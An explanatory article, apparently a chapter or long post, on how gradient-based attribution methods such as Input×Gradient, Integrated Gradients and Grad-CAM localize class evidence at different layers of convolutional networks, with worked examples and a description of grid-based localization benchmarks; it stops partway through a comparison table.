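# How well gradient-based attribution methods localize class evidence at different layers of convolutional networks

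## What it means to attribute a prediction to a layer

Attribution methods estimate which parts of an input led a neural network to its output. For an image classifier, such a method takes one image and one class, say "goldfish", and returns an attribution map, an array of numbers giving each location's contribution to the network's score for that class. Drawn as a heatmap over the photograph, the map is supposed to show whether the score came from the fish or from the bowl. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) cites classifiers that relied on the wrong evidence, recognising horses by a copyright watermark and pneumonia by a metal token in the X-ray.

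The same calculation can attribute a prediction to the input pixels or to the activations of any later layer, and the choice of layer changes the resulting map considerably.

### The network as a chain of layers

A convolutional network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. The first array is the image, with a height, a width and three colour channels. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, often three positions by three, across the array. At every position, each filter multiplies the numbers under it by its learned weights and adds up the products. One filter's outputs over all positions form a new channel, also called a feature map, and the individual numbers are called activations. A ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, usually follows. Pooling layers shrink the grid, most often by max-pooling, which keeps only the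 largest activation in each small block. As the array passes through the network, its height and width shrink and it gains channels. VGG-16, a sixteen-layer network common in this literature, takes images 224 pixels wide and has a grid of 14 by 14 positions at its last convolution.

Each activation corresponds to a rough location in the image. Its receptive field is the region of the image that can influence it, and this region grows with depth. One three-by-three convolution covers three pixels across, two in a row cover five, and each pooling step further widens the area that later filters cover. By the last convolution of VGG-16, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide, which is most of the image.

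After the final layer, meaning the last one with spatial positions, the network combines the activations from all positions into one raw score per class, called the logit. VGG networks do this with fully connected layers, where every output has a separate weight for every input. ResNets and many other networks use global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions, and then apply a single linear layer to the averages. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Most attribution work explains the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred it because a class's probability can rise simply when the other classes' scores fall.

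The gradient of the logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit changes when that activation changes slightly and the rest of its layer stays fixed. One backward pass, starting at the logit, yields the gradients for every layer. During this pass, a ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input was negative, and a max-pooling layer passes it only to the position that held the largest value.

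### Moving a method to a later layer

Most attribution methods were designed for pixels, but carrying them to a later layer takes only a change of viewpoint, which Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, write as a split of the network into two parts:

$$f = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, and $f_{\text{explain}}$, the head, is everything after it. The attribution method treats $f_{\text{pre}}$ as preprocessing and the activations $f_{\text{pre}}(x)$ as the input to be explained. For example, a method that multiplies pixels by their gradients at the input layer multiplies activations by their gradients at a later layer. At the input layer, $f_{\text{pre}}$ does nothing and the head is the whole network. At the final layer of a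 ResNet, the head is only an average and a linear layer.

The map has the same spatial resolution as the layer. To overlay a 14-by-14 map on a photograph, people enlarge it, usually by bilinear interpolation, so each cell represents a block about 16 pixels wide. Draelos and Carin call this acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. That seems right for the centre of a receptive field but less obviously right for the rest, since an activation in the upper left of a VGG-16 map can depend on pixels well outside its own block.

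This is the main thing a late split leaves unexplained. A map at the final layer accounts for the head: it tells us which activations raised the logit. It is silent on why those activations were high, that is, on which edges, textures or colours $f_{\text{pre}}$ turned into them, and where in the photograph they lay. Suppose a channel that responds to goldfish is strongly active in one cell because of something at the far edge of that cell's receptive field. The map can then be perfectly correct about the head and still point to the wrong part of the image. An earlier split explains more of the network, at the price of a longer and more nonlinear head. (A split after global average pooling would leave no positions at all, and so no map.)

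### Four methods and their formulas

$A_p^k$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$ in the chosen layer, and $s$ is the logit of the class. At the input layer, the activations are the pixel values. Each method below produces one number per position.

**The plain gradient.** Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients. For each position they took the largest magnitude over the colour channels:

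$$M_p^{\text{grad}} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_p^k} \right|$$

A high value marks a place where a small change would change the logit a lot. The formula ignores whether the logit would rise or fall. It also ignores the size of the activation, except for the activation's indirect effect on the gradient. Researchers usually compute this value at the input layer.

**Input×Gradient (IxG).** Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, found that multiplying the gradient by the input improved the maps substantially:

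$$M_p^{\text{IxG}} = \sum_k A_p^k \, \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_p^k}$$

Multiplying an activation by the gradient of the class logit with respect to it gives a first-order estimate of how much the logit would fall if that activation were set to zero. The estimate is inexact when the gradient changes as the activation moves to zero, which it may do. Positive products are evidence for the class, and negative products are evidence against it. Input×Gradient (IxG) usually refers to a map over pixels, in which the products are summed over the three colour channels. Draelos and Carin apply the same formula at the last convolutional layer and call it HiResCAM.

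**Integrated Gradients (IG).** A gradient taken at a single point can miss an input that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so IxG assigns nothing to $x$, although $x$ is the only thing that could have produced the output of 1. Their remedy is to choose a baseline $B$, a neutral input such as a black image, and to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

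$$M_p^{\text{IG}} = \sum_k (A_p^k - B_p^k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_p^k}\Big(B + t\,(A - B)\Big)\, dt$$

In the one-variable case with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. In general, the attributions add up to the logit at the input minus the logit at the baseline, a property the paper calls completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. IG is normally applied to pixels. At a later layer, the user has to choose an array of activations as the baseline, such as all zeros or the activations a black image produces.

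**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first give each channel a single weight, its gradient averaged over all $Z$ positions. They then add up the channels with these weights and set negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_p \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_p^k}, \qquad M_p^{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A_p^k \Big)$$

The gradient here determines only the weight of each channel, so the regions the map highlights depend on where the weighted channels are active. The definition allows any convolutional layer, but the standard choice is the last one, where Selvaraju and colleagues expected "the best compromise between high-level semantics and detailed spatial information". They added the final ReLU to keep only evidence in favour of the class, and they report that localization gets worse without it.

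### An example small enough to do by hand

As an example, suppose a layer has two positions, left and right, and two channels. The head is a single linear layer with no constant term, so it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, activation | 1 | 4 |
| Channel 1, weight | 3 | −1 |
| Channel 2, activation | 2 | 1 |
| Channel 2, weight | 1 | 1 |

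The logit is 3·1 + (−1)·4 + 1·2 + 1·1 = 2. Because the head is linear, the gradient of the logit with respect to each activation is that activation's weight.

The plain gradient gives 3 on the left and 1 on the right, taking the larger weight magnitude on each side. IxG gives 3·1 + 1·2 = 5 on the left and (−1)·4 + 1·1 = −3 on the right. IG with a baseline of zeros gives the same values because the gradient of a linear head is constant along the path IG averages over. Grad-CAM's channel weights are (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so its map is 1·1 + 1·2 = 3 on the left and 1·4 + 1·1 = 5 on the right.

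| Map | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Input×Gradient | 5 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 5 | −3 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 5 |

The correct attribution is known in this case. The left position added 5 to the logit and the right position subtracted 3, leaving 2. IxG and IG recover both contributions exactly, but Grad-CAM peaks on the right, the position that counted against the class. The error comes from averaging the weights across positions. Channel 1 has a weight of 3 on the left and −1 on the right, and Grad-CAM replaces both with their average, 1, so the strong activation on the right looks like support for the class.

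The example follows Draelos and Carin's proof that, for any network ending in one fully connected layer, multiplying activation by gradient at the last convolutional layer gives each location's share of the logit, apart from the constant term. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee for these networks. If the head begins with global average pooling, however, each channel has the same weight at every location, so the two methods agree. The proof covers neither method when several fully connected layers follow the last convolution, as in VGG-16.

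A map that departs from the network's own arithmetic can still match an object's outline more closely. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps with hand-drawn object outlines on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs of twenty kinds of object. They used networks ending in one fully connected layer, the case their proof covers. They measured intersection over union, the area that map and object share divided by the area they cover together. On a ResNet variant, Grad-CAM averaged 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%; on a DenseNet variant, the gap was half a point. They suggest that Grad-CAM tends to spread beyond the locations the network used and so happens to cover more of the object. Overlap with the object is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, which is how far the map reflects what the network used.

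### The comparison that needs untangling

Studies of localization often compare these gradient methods with a few others. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which redistributes the class score backwards from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels, keeping the total constant at each step. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used occlusion, which covers one portion of the image at a time and records the change in the classifier's output. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) runs the network on many randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, weighting each mask by the class score for its copy, so it needs no access to the network's internals.

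Grad-CAM has long had a reputation for localizing better than pixel-level gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it on the ImageNet localization task, which requires both the correct class and a box around the object. They kept the part of the map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. With the same VGG-16 network, the error for the top prediction was 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 61.12% for boxes derived from the plain gradient at the pixels. Both figures include the 30.38% of images that the network misclassifies, so the difference of 4.6 points comes entirely from the boxes. The maps look more different than these error rates suggest. A Grad-CAM map is typically a smooth blob over the object, while an IG map at the pixels tends to show scattered speckles caused by gradient noise.

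As usually computed, Grad-CAM explains only the short stretch of network after the last convolution, while IG explains the whole network. Rao and colleagues object that the methods applied late are solving "a much easier problem". The usual comparison changes both the formula and the layer, so we can't tell from it which one improves localization. Averaging the gradients over positions may help, or IG might localize as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolution, and Grad-CAM as badly as IG near the pixels. Separating the two effects requires running each method at each layer and scoring all the maps in the same way, for instance by the share of positive attribution that falls on the right part of the image.

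## What the formulas predict at early and late layers

Part of how IxG, IG and Grad-CAM compare across layers follows from their definitions. In a network whose head is global average pooling and one linear layer, all three produce the same map at the final layer. At earlier layers their maps differ, and Grad-CAM can fail there for a reason that doesn't apply to the other two.

### What the maps add up to

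Once an image has determined which ReLUs are on and which activations win their pooling blocks, only multiplication by fixed weights and addition remain. Near that image, the logit is therefore a linear function of the activations at any chosen layer:

$$s = \sum_p \sum_k A_p^k \, \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_p^k} + c$$

The constant $c$ is the combined effect of the biases, the fixed numbers that layers add to their outputs. The double sum is the sum of the IxG map over all positions, so the map's total is $s - c$. Rao and colleagues note this property for piecewise linear models at the pixels. It also holds at later layers, but $c$ is different there because it includes only the effect of the biases in the head.

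The bias term can be larger than the logit. Suppose a single activation $y$ feeds the head $\text{ReLU}(y - 1)$. At $y = 1.1$ the logit is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so IxG credits the activation with 1.1, eleven times the logit. The bias of −1 makes up the difference. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call this overshooting. (Their printed example puts the activation just below the threshold, where the gradient is in fact zero. The problem they describe begins just above it.)

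Batch normalization, which ResNets use to rescale each channel and shift it by a learned amount, adds many more such constants. Rao and colleagues argue that it centres a layer's inputs around zero, which effectively randomizes the signs of the individual products, so that the biases encode whether a feature counts for or against a class. If they are right, an IxG map at an early layer of a ResNet omits part of the evidence, because the biases are not tied to any position.

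IG has no such leftover constant because it satisfies completeness. Along its path, the logit changes at a rate equal to the sum of each activation's rate of change times its current gradient, and integrating that rate gives the logit's total change. In the example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 0 until $y$ reaches 1 and 1 after that, so IG correctly assigns 0.1.

Biases are also the only reason IG with a zero baseline differs from IxG. In a head without biases, multiplying all the activations by a positive factor multiplies every later value by the same factor. No ReLU switches on or off, and the largest input in each max-pooling window stays the largest, so the gradient is the same along the path and its average equals its value at the end. This gives some reason to expect IG to share most of IxG's strengths and weaknesses.

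None of this determines where the attribution lies. A total of 5 could come from 5 at one position, or from +105 and −100 scattered over the whole image. These two maps would get very different scores on a metric based on the share of positive attribution in the right area.

### Why three methods agree after global average pooling

Take the final layer of a ResNet, with $Z$ positions, linear weights $w_k$ for the class and a bias $b$:

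$$s = b + \sum_k w_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_p A_p^k \right)$$

Raise one activation in channel $k$ by a small amount $\epsilon$. The channel's average rises by $\epsilon / Z$, and the logit by $w_k \epsilon / Z$. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_p^k} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

The position $p$ does not appear on the right, so every position in a channel has the same gradient. Inserting this into the four definitions gives:

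| Method | Step | Map at position $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| IxG | Multiply by the activation, sum over channels | $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A_p^k$ |
| IG, zero baseline | The average of a constant gradient is that gradient | $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A_p^k$ |
| Grad-CAM before its ReLU | The average over positions is again $w_k / Z$ | $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A_p^k$ |
| Plain gradient | Take the largest magnitude over channels | $\frac{1}{Z}\max_k \lvert w_k \rvert$ |

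The first three maps are identical. Apart from the factor $1/Z$, they also match the map from Class Activation Mapping (CAM), an older method that multiplies each channel by its weight in the last linear layer and works only for this kind of head. Draelos and Carin give a similar proof for CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM, and list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks it covers. The plain gradient has the same value at every position and, since the weights are fixed, for every photograph. Any region's share of the attribution equals its share of the area, so the plain gradient can't localize anything at this layer.

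The three methods can still differ slightly in practice. IG changes if the baseline is the activations of a black image, because those are generally not zero. Grad-CAM removes negative values before the map is enlarged, whereas a benchmark may enlarge an IxG map first and then remove them, which gives slightly different values near the boundary between positive and negative areas. The Grad-CAM function in Captum, a library of attribution methods, also leaves out the final ReLU by default.

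The methods stop agreeing one convolution earlier. An activation there feeds several filters at neighbouring positions, and the ReLU after each filter lets the gradient through only where the filter's output was positive. Which outputs are positive depends on the image content around the activation, so the gradient varies from place to place within a channel, and methods that average it give different results from methods that don't.

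### VGG heads

In a VGG network, the gradient varies across positions even at the last convolution. VGG-16 max-pools the 14-by-14 grid in blocks of four positions, which leaves a 7-by-7 grid, and then applies three fully connected layers. Within a channel, only the position with the largest activation in each block can have a nonzero gradient. The first fully connected layer also has a separate weight for each remaining position, so the same feature can raise the class score in one corner and lower it in another.

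The sums for IxG and IG still hold here, but the three maps no longer coincide. Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradients over all positions, including those where the gradient is zero, and multiplies every activation in the channel by that average, even activations that are not the maximum in their block. Setting one of these non-maximal activations to zero would not change the logit, but Grad-CAM still gives it an attribution proportional to its size. IxG and zero-baseline IG both give it zero attribution. This holds for IG because scaling all activations together never changes which one is the maximum in a block. IG and IxG differ only through the biases of the fully connected layers.

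Draelos and Carin know of no gradient-based method that is consistently specific to the class and guaranteed to show only the locations the network used, whatever the architecture or layer. They recommend a network with a single fully connected layer wherever the explanation has to be trustworthy. Two of their examples, from a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans, show how averaging can affect the map. For two lung findings, the position-specific map highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart for the same network and scans. We can't tell from two examples how often this happens, but a doctor could easily have concluded from the Grad-CAM maps that the network was using the wrong organ.

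### Averaging at an early layer

Near the input, channels respond to simple patterns such as edges. Suppose a vertical-edge channel has activation 2 at one position on a cat's outline and at another on a dog's outline. Later layers combine each edge with its surroundings, so the gradient of the cat logit may be +1 at the position on the cat and −1 at the position on the dog.

IxG multiplies the activation by the gradient at each position and gives +2 and −2. Grad-CAM first averages the two gradients, which gives the channel a weight of 0, so the channel disappears from the map even though it was informative at both positions. If the gradients had been +1 and −0.5, the weight would have been 0.25, and Grad-CAM would have given +0.5 to both the cat and the dog.

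The general case has the same structure. Write each gradient as the channel's average plus a deviation, $\partial s / \partial A_p^k = \alpha_k + \delta_p^k$, where the deviations in a channel add up to zero. Then

$$M_p^{\text{IxG}} = \underbrace{\sum_k \alpha_k A_p^k}_{\text{Grad-CAM before its ReLU}} + \sum_k \delta_p^k A_p^k$$

Grad-CAM drops the second sum. At a layer that feeds directly into global average pooling, the deviations are all zero, so Grad-CAM loses nothing. At an early layer the deviations can make up most of the gradient, and without them the class affects the map only through one number per channel. In the extreme case, where Grad-CAM is applied to the input pixels, it computes one number for each of the three colour channels and returns a weighted sum of red, green and blue, which is a greyscale copy of the photograph. The last convolution of VGG-16 has 512 channels,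 many of them active only on features that few classes share, so weighting the channels nearly amounts to selecting the locations of the class evidence.

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, explain Grad-CAM's failure in much the same way. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over positions, so every position gets the same gradient vector whatever the image shows there. If the activations also respond to dogs and cats alike, multiplying them by that vector can't separate the two. To check the point about activations, they measured how strongly a layer's activations differ between images and how well a linear classifier can predict the class from them. Both measures generally rose with depth.

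Selvaraju and colleagues observed that their maps for a "tiger cat" got progressively worse at shallower layers of VGG-16. They also tried averaging the absolute values of the gradients, which prevents cancellation. In the edge example, this gives the channel a weight of 1 and a map of +2 on both the cat and the dog, so the channel contributes again but the map still doesn't distinguish the two animals. On ImageNet, the change reduced their localization error by 1.5%, but the maps looked slightly worse. As they point out, most ImageNet images contain only one class, so this test hardly penalizes a map for failing to tell classes apart.

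The algebra does not show that IxG succeeds where Grad-CAM fails. The +1 and −1 in the example might be real evidence about a cat and a dog, or they might swap if the photograph shifted by a pixel. In the second case, a position-specific map would show these values accurately, but they would be useless for localization.

### HiResCAM and LayerCAM

Two variants of Grad-CAM leave out the averaging. One is HiResCAM, which applies the IxG formula at a convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin argue that in Grad-CAM, each channel's contribution must either keep the pattern of its activations everywhere or reverse it everywhere, while HiResCAM's position-specific gradients can strengthen a channel in one place and reverse it in another. They make no guarantee for HiResCAM at early layers.

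Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, had localization in mind. They wanted usable maps from several layers, so that they could combine the rough location in a late map with the detail in earlier ones. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes their method as HiResCAM with a further ReLU on the gradients, and *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) writes the same formula out for each position:

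$$M_p^{\text{LayerCAM}} = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \text{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_p^k} \right) A_p^k \right)$$

In the edge example LayerCAM gives +2 on the cat and 0 on the dog, the best-looking map so far. The inner ReLU has a price, though. It discards evidence against the class before that evidence can offset anything. Suppose two channels both have activation 3 at some position, with gradients +1 and −2. HiResCAM gives 3 − 6 = −3, so the position counts against the class. LayerCAM gives +3. For the same reason its map no longer adds up to the logit, and after global average pooling it differs from the other three whenever an active channel has a negative weight. (If the activations come straight from a ReLU, the outer ReLU has no effect, because nothing negative remains to be removed.)

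### Extract and aggregate

Rebuffi and colleagues place most of these formulas in one two-step scheme based on the gradients used in training. A convolutional layer applies the same parameters at every position, so the gradient with respect to those parameters is a sum with one term per position. The first step, extraction, takes these terms before they are summed. Each term measures how much its position would contribute to changing the layer's parameters in a training step. The second step, aggregation, reduces each term, a vector or a matrix, to a single number.

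This would seem to require a layer with suitable parameters at the chosen point. Rebuffi and colleagues get around that with a virtual identity layer, an imaginary layer whose output equals its input. It can add a bias of 0 to each channel, multiply each channel by 1, or apply a one-by-one convolution that copies every channel. Nothing changes in the forward or backward pass, but there are now parameters to differentiate. Consider the scaling version, with a factor $a_k = 1$ for each channel. By the chain rule,

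$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_k} = \sum_p \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_p^k} \, A_p^k$$

The terms of this sum are the products of activation and gradient. Adding them up over channels at one position gives IxG. (Rebuffi and colleagues differentiate the training loss; the algebra is the same for the logit.) With $g_p$ and $A_p$ for the vectors of gradients and activations at position $p$, and $\odot$ for multiplication channel by channel, their table of methods becomes:

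| Virtual layer | Term at a position | Aggregation | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | $g_p$ | Largest magnitude | Plain gradient |
| Scaling | $g_p \odot A_p$ | Sum | IxG |
| Scaling | $g_p \odot A_p$ | Remove negatives, then take the length | Selective NormGrad |
| One-by-one convolution | $g_p A_p^\top$ | Length of the matrix as one long vector | NormGrad |

Grad-CAM can be computed from terms taken at single positions only at the layer where global average pooling is applied. There it equals the scaling-layer formula summed over channels, with negative values set to zero. At other layers, its value at each position also depends on the gradients at all other positions, which single-position terms don't include.

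The last row is a method that Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019), in *NormGrad*, had introduced a year earlier. The matrix $g_p A_p^\top$ contains every gradient multiplied by every activation at that position, and its length factorizes:

$$M_p^{\text{NormGrad}} = \lVert g_p \rVert \, \lVert A_p \rVert$$

IxG is the dot product of the same two vectors, which equals the product of their norms times the cosine of the angle between them. The sign of IxG, and much of its dependence on the class, come from that angle, which NormGrad leaves out. NormGrad therefore marks places that matter for or against the class without distinguishing them, and gives +2 and +2 in the edge example. In the 2019 paper's example of a photograph of a cat and a dog, NormGrad produces readable maps at five depths of VGG-16, but they highlight both animals when the class is the cat.

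At a layer followed directly by global average pooling, the gradient vector is the same at every position. A NormGrad map there is the length of the activation vector at each position multiplied by a constant, so its shape is identical for all thousand ImageNet classes. Selective NormGrad restores some dependence on the class by removing negative products of activation and gradient before computing the norm.

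The virtual layer is a device for deriving formulas, but using it in place of the real convolution next to it makes little difference for NormGrad. Rebuffi and colleagues compared both versions on 50,000 ImageNet images and found mean correlations of 94% to 99% between the two versions' maps at nine layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

### Two paths for Integrated Gradients

Applying IG at a later layer requires choosing whether the straight path runs through activation space or image space. Rao and colleagues treat everything before the layer as preprocessing, so the activations move in a straight line from a baseline array to their actual values. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead move the image in a straight line from a black image $x'$ to the photograph $x$, and the network computes the activations at each point. They call the result conductance.

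Their formula sums over all pixels. For each pixel, it multiplies the pixel's total change by the gradient of the logit with respect to the hidden unit and by the gradient of the unit with respect to the pixel, and integrates along the path. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the chain rule removes the sum. Added up over pixels, the pixel changes times the unit's gradients are simply the rate at which the unit changes as the image fades in. With $A_p^k(t)$ for the activation that the image $x' + t(x - x')$ produces,

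$$\text{Cond}_p^k = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_p^k(t)} \, \frac{dA_p^k(t)}{dt} \, dt$$

Conductance is thus also an integrated gradient on the hidden layer, but along a curve. In practice, one takes small steps from the black image to the photograph, multiplies the unit's gradient at each step by the change in its activation, and adds up the products.

A small example shows that the path matters. Let the image be one number $x$ that rises from 0 to 1. One hidden unit outputs $h_1 = x$, another outputs $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, and the logit is $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$. Both units and the logit start at 0 and end at 1.

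| | First unit | Second unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IxG | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG, straight line between activations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

On the straight line between activations, the two units rise together, their sum passes 1 halfway, and each is credited with half of the logit. Along the image path, the second unit stays at zero until $x$ reaches one half, and the sum passes 1 only at two thirds. During the final third, the second unit rises twice as fast as the first, so it is credited with twice as much. IxG overshoots the logit by 1, the size of the bias.

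Both versions of IG are complete, and their attributions have the same total when they start from the same activations. Integrating along the straight line between activations gives attributions that depend only on the head, but the line may include combinations of activations that no image produces. In the example, no value of $x$ sets both units to one half. Conductance uses only activations that the earlier layers produce, though for partly faded photographs, and its attributions depend on those layers as well as the head. At the final layer of a ResNet, the gradient is constant, so attributions depend only on the starting and ending activations. If these are the same, then both versions give the same attributions.

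The evidence on whether conductance improves on activation times gradient is mixed. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters from a GoogLeNet one at a time, on 100 ImageNet images, and compared the drop in the logit with each measure. Activation times gradient correlated with the drop at 0.92 and conductance at 0.79. They warn that removing one filter at a time closely resembles taking a gradient, which favours activation times gradient. They also used each measure to pick filters and trained a small classifier on them. With five filters, conductance gave 69% accuracy against 57%, but with twenty the gap shrank to about three points. Shrikumar and colleagues found practically no difference between conductance and gradient times change from the baseline on a small network for handwritten digits. All of these tests scored filters or individual neurons, so they leave open how the path affects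 where in the image the attribution falls.

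## How grid benchmarks are built and scored

The algebra determines the sum of an attribution map, but not where in the image the attribution lies. To score the location, a benchmark must treat some region of the image as correct. Older benchmarks used boxes or outlines people had drawn around objects. Grid benchmarks join several photographs into one image and treat the whole photograph showing the class being scored as correct.

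### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They chose a class present in a photograph, took the highest point of the map for that class, and counted a hit if it lay on any annotated object of the class. A class's accuracy is its hits divided by its hits plus misses, and the final score is the mean over classes. They used the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, which have boxes around the objects, and about 40,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlines for 80 kinds of object.

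Many photographs show one large object in the middle, which makes it easy to hit. Pointing at the centre of every VOC image scored 69.5%, not far below the 76.0% for the plain gradient on VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored a harder subset, in which the objects of the class cover less than a quarter of the image and another kind of object is present. On that subset, pointing at the centre scored 42.6% and the gradient scored 56.8%. Newer datasets have the same problem. With the boxes around ImageNet objects used in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a random point scores about 61%.

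Using a single point also makes it hard to compare coarse maps with fine ones. Some of the maps in the original test were only seven positions across, so Zhang and colleagues widened every target region by 15 pixels. In Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, a map with several equally high points scores a hit if any of them lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that maps made of uniform patches can have hundreds or thousands of tied points. Picking one at random instead removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that score patches of the image.

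Later versions of the pointing game use more of the attribution map. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) counts every point above a threshold as a hit or a miss. The energy-based pointing game in *Score-CAM* (2019) measures the share of the map's total value that falls inside the object's bounding box. Grid benchmarks use a similar score.

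### From boxes to whole photographs

Measuring the share of attribution inside a box still penalizes a map for highlighting evidence outside it, even if the network relied on that evidence. Zhang and colleagues list as failures one photograph in which the map for "sink" peaked on the faucet and another in which the map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. Faucets and sinks usually appear together, so the network may have learned to use faucets as evidence for sinks. If it did, the map correctly located the network's evidence but still counted as a miss. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) accordingly treats the pointing game as a measure of plausibility, meaning agreement with human annotations.

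Rao and colleagues give two reasons for using grids instead of bounding boxes. A map isn't penalized for marking the context around an object, because the whole photograph counts as correct. Grids also need only class labels, so they work for datasets without bounding boxes.

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) adapted the pointing game in this way in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*. They wanted to compare maps from other attribution methods with those from their CoDA-Nets, networks whose class scores split into contributions from individual pixels. They arranged images from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two datasets of very small images, in 3×3 grids in which each class appears at most once. The localization score for a class was the share of positive attribution that fell on its image, so a perfect map scores 1 and attribution spread evenly over the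 grid scores 1/9. They used the 500 CIFAR-10 images and 250 TinyImageNet images with the highest network scores for their true class, because a map can only be expected to highlight an image that the network can classify when shown alone.

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, compose their grids differently. Each of their mosaics is a 2×2 grid with two images of the target class and two images from randomly chosen other classes, all in random positions. With $R$ for the sum of positive attribution over a region, the Focus score is

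$$F = \frac{R(\text{target image 1}) + R(\text{target image 2})}{R(\text{whole mosaic})}$$

Images of the target class fill half of the mosaic, so the chance level is 0.5. The score $F$ is also the probability that a pixel drawn at random, with chances proportional to its positive attribution, lies on an image of the target class.

Arias-Duart and colleagues randomized the positions because of an experiment with Grad-CAM on a VGG-16 that distinguishes cats from dogs. They scored 2,812 mosaics for each possible placement of the two cats. Scores tended to be higher when the cats were next to each other, especially in the top row. To check that the score depends on the network, they also replaced the trained weights with random ones, which lowered the mean Focus from 0.94 to 0.49.

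### Building and scoring a grid

The usual name for the version with one image per class is the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG). Rao and colleagues run it on ImageNet as follows:

1. They run the network on single validation images and keep those that it classifies with a confidence of at least 0.99.
2. They place four of these images, all from different classes, in a 2×2 grid. Each image is 224 pixels wide, so the grid is 448 pixels wide. In total, 2,000 images make 500 grids.
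3. They run the convolutional layers over the whole grid at once.
4. They apply the network's classifier at every position of the resulting activations and average the results, which gives one logit per class for the whole grid.
5. They compute the attribution map for one of the four classes at the chosen layer, add it up over channels, and enlarge it to 448 by 448 pixels.
6. They calculate the localization score, then repeat the last two steps for the other three classes. This gives 2,000 scores for each method at each layer.

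Let $S_i$ be the sum of all the positive attribution in cell $i$. In an $n \times n$ grid, the localization score of that cell is

$$L_i = \frac{S_i}{S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_{n^2}}$$

If the map for "goldfish" has positive attribution of 6 in the goldfish cell and 2, 1 and 1 in the other three, the score is 6/(6 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. Attribution spread evenly over an $n \times n$ grid would score $1/n^2$, which is 0.25 here. The score doesn't depend on where in the goldfish cell the attribution lies, so a map that highlights the bowl scores as well as one that highlights the fish. This allows for context, but it also means the benchmark can't detect errors inside the correct cell.

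GridPG is still in use. *DAVE* (2026) applies it to vision transformers, again with 500 grids of 2×2 images. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a certified version, which tests how well localization holds up when the input is noisy. *How to Probe* (2025) uses GridPG to compare networks trained in different ways, with 500 grids of 3×3 images.

### How the design affects the score

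**Grid size.** In the goldfish example, the correct cell has 4.5 times as much positive attribution as the average wrong cell. The same ratio would give very different scores on the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Grid | Correct cells | Chance level | Score at a ratio of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Böhle and colleagues | 3×3 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
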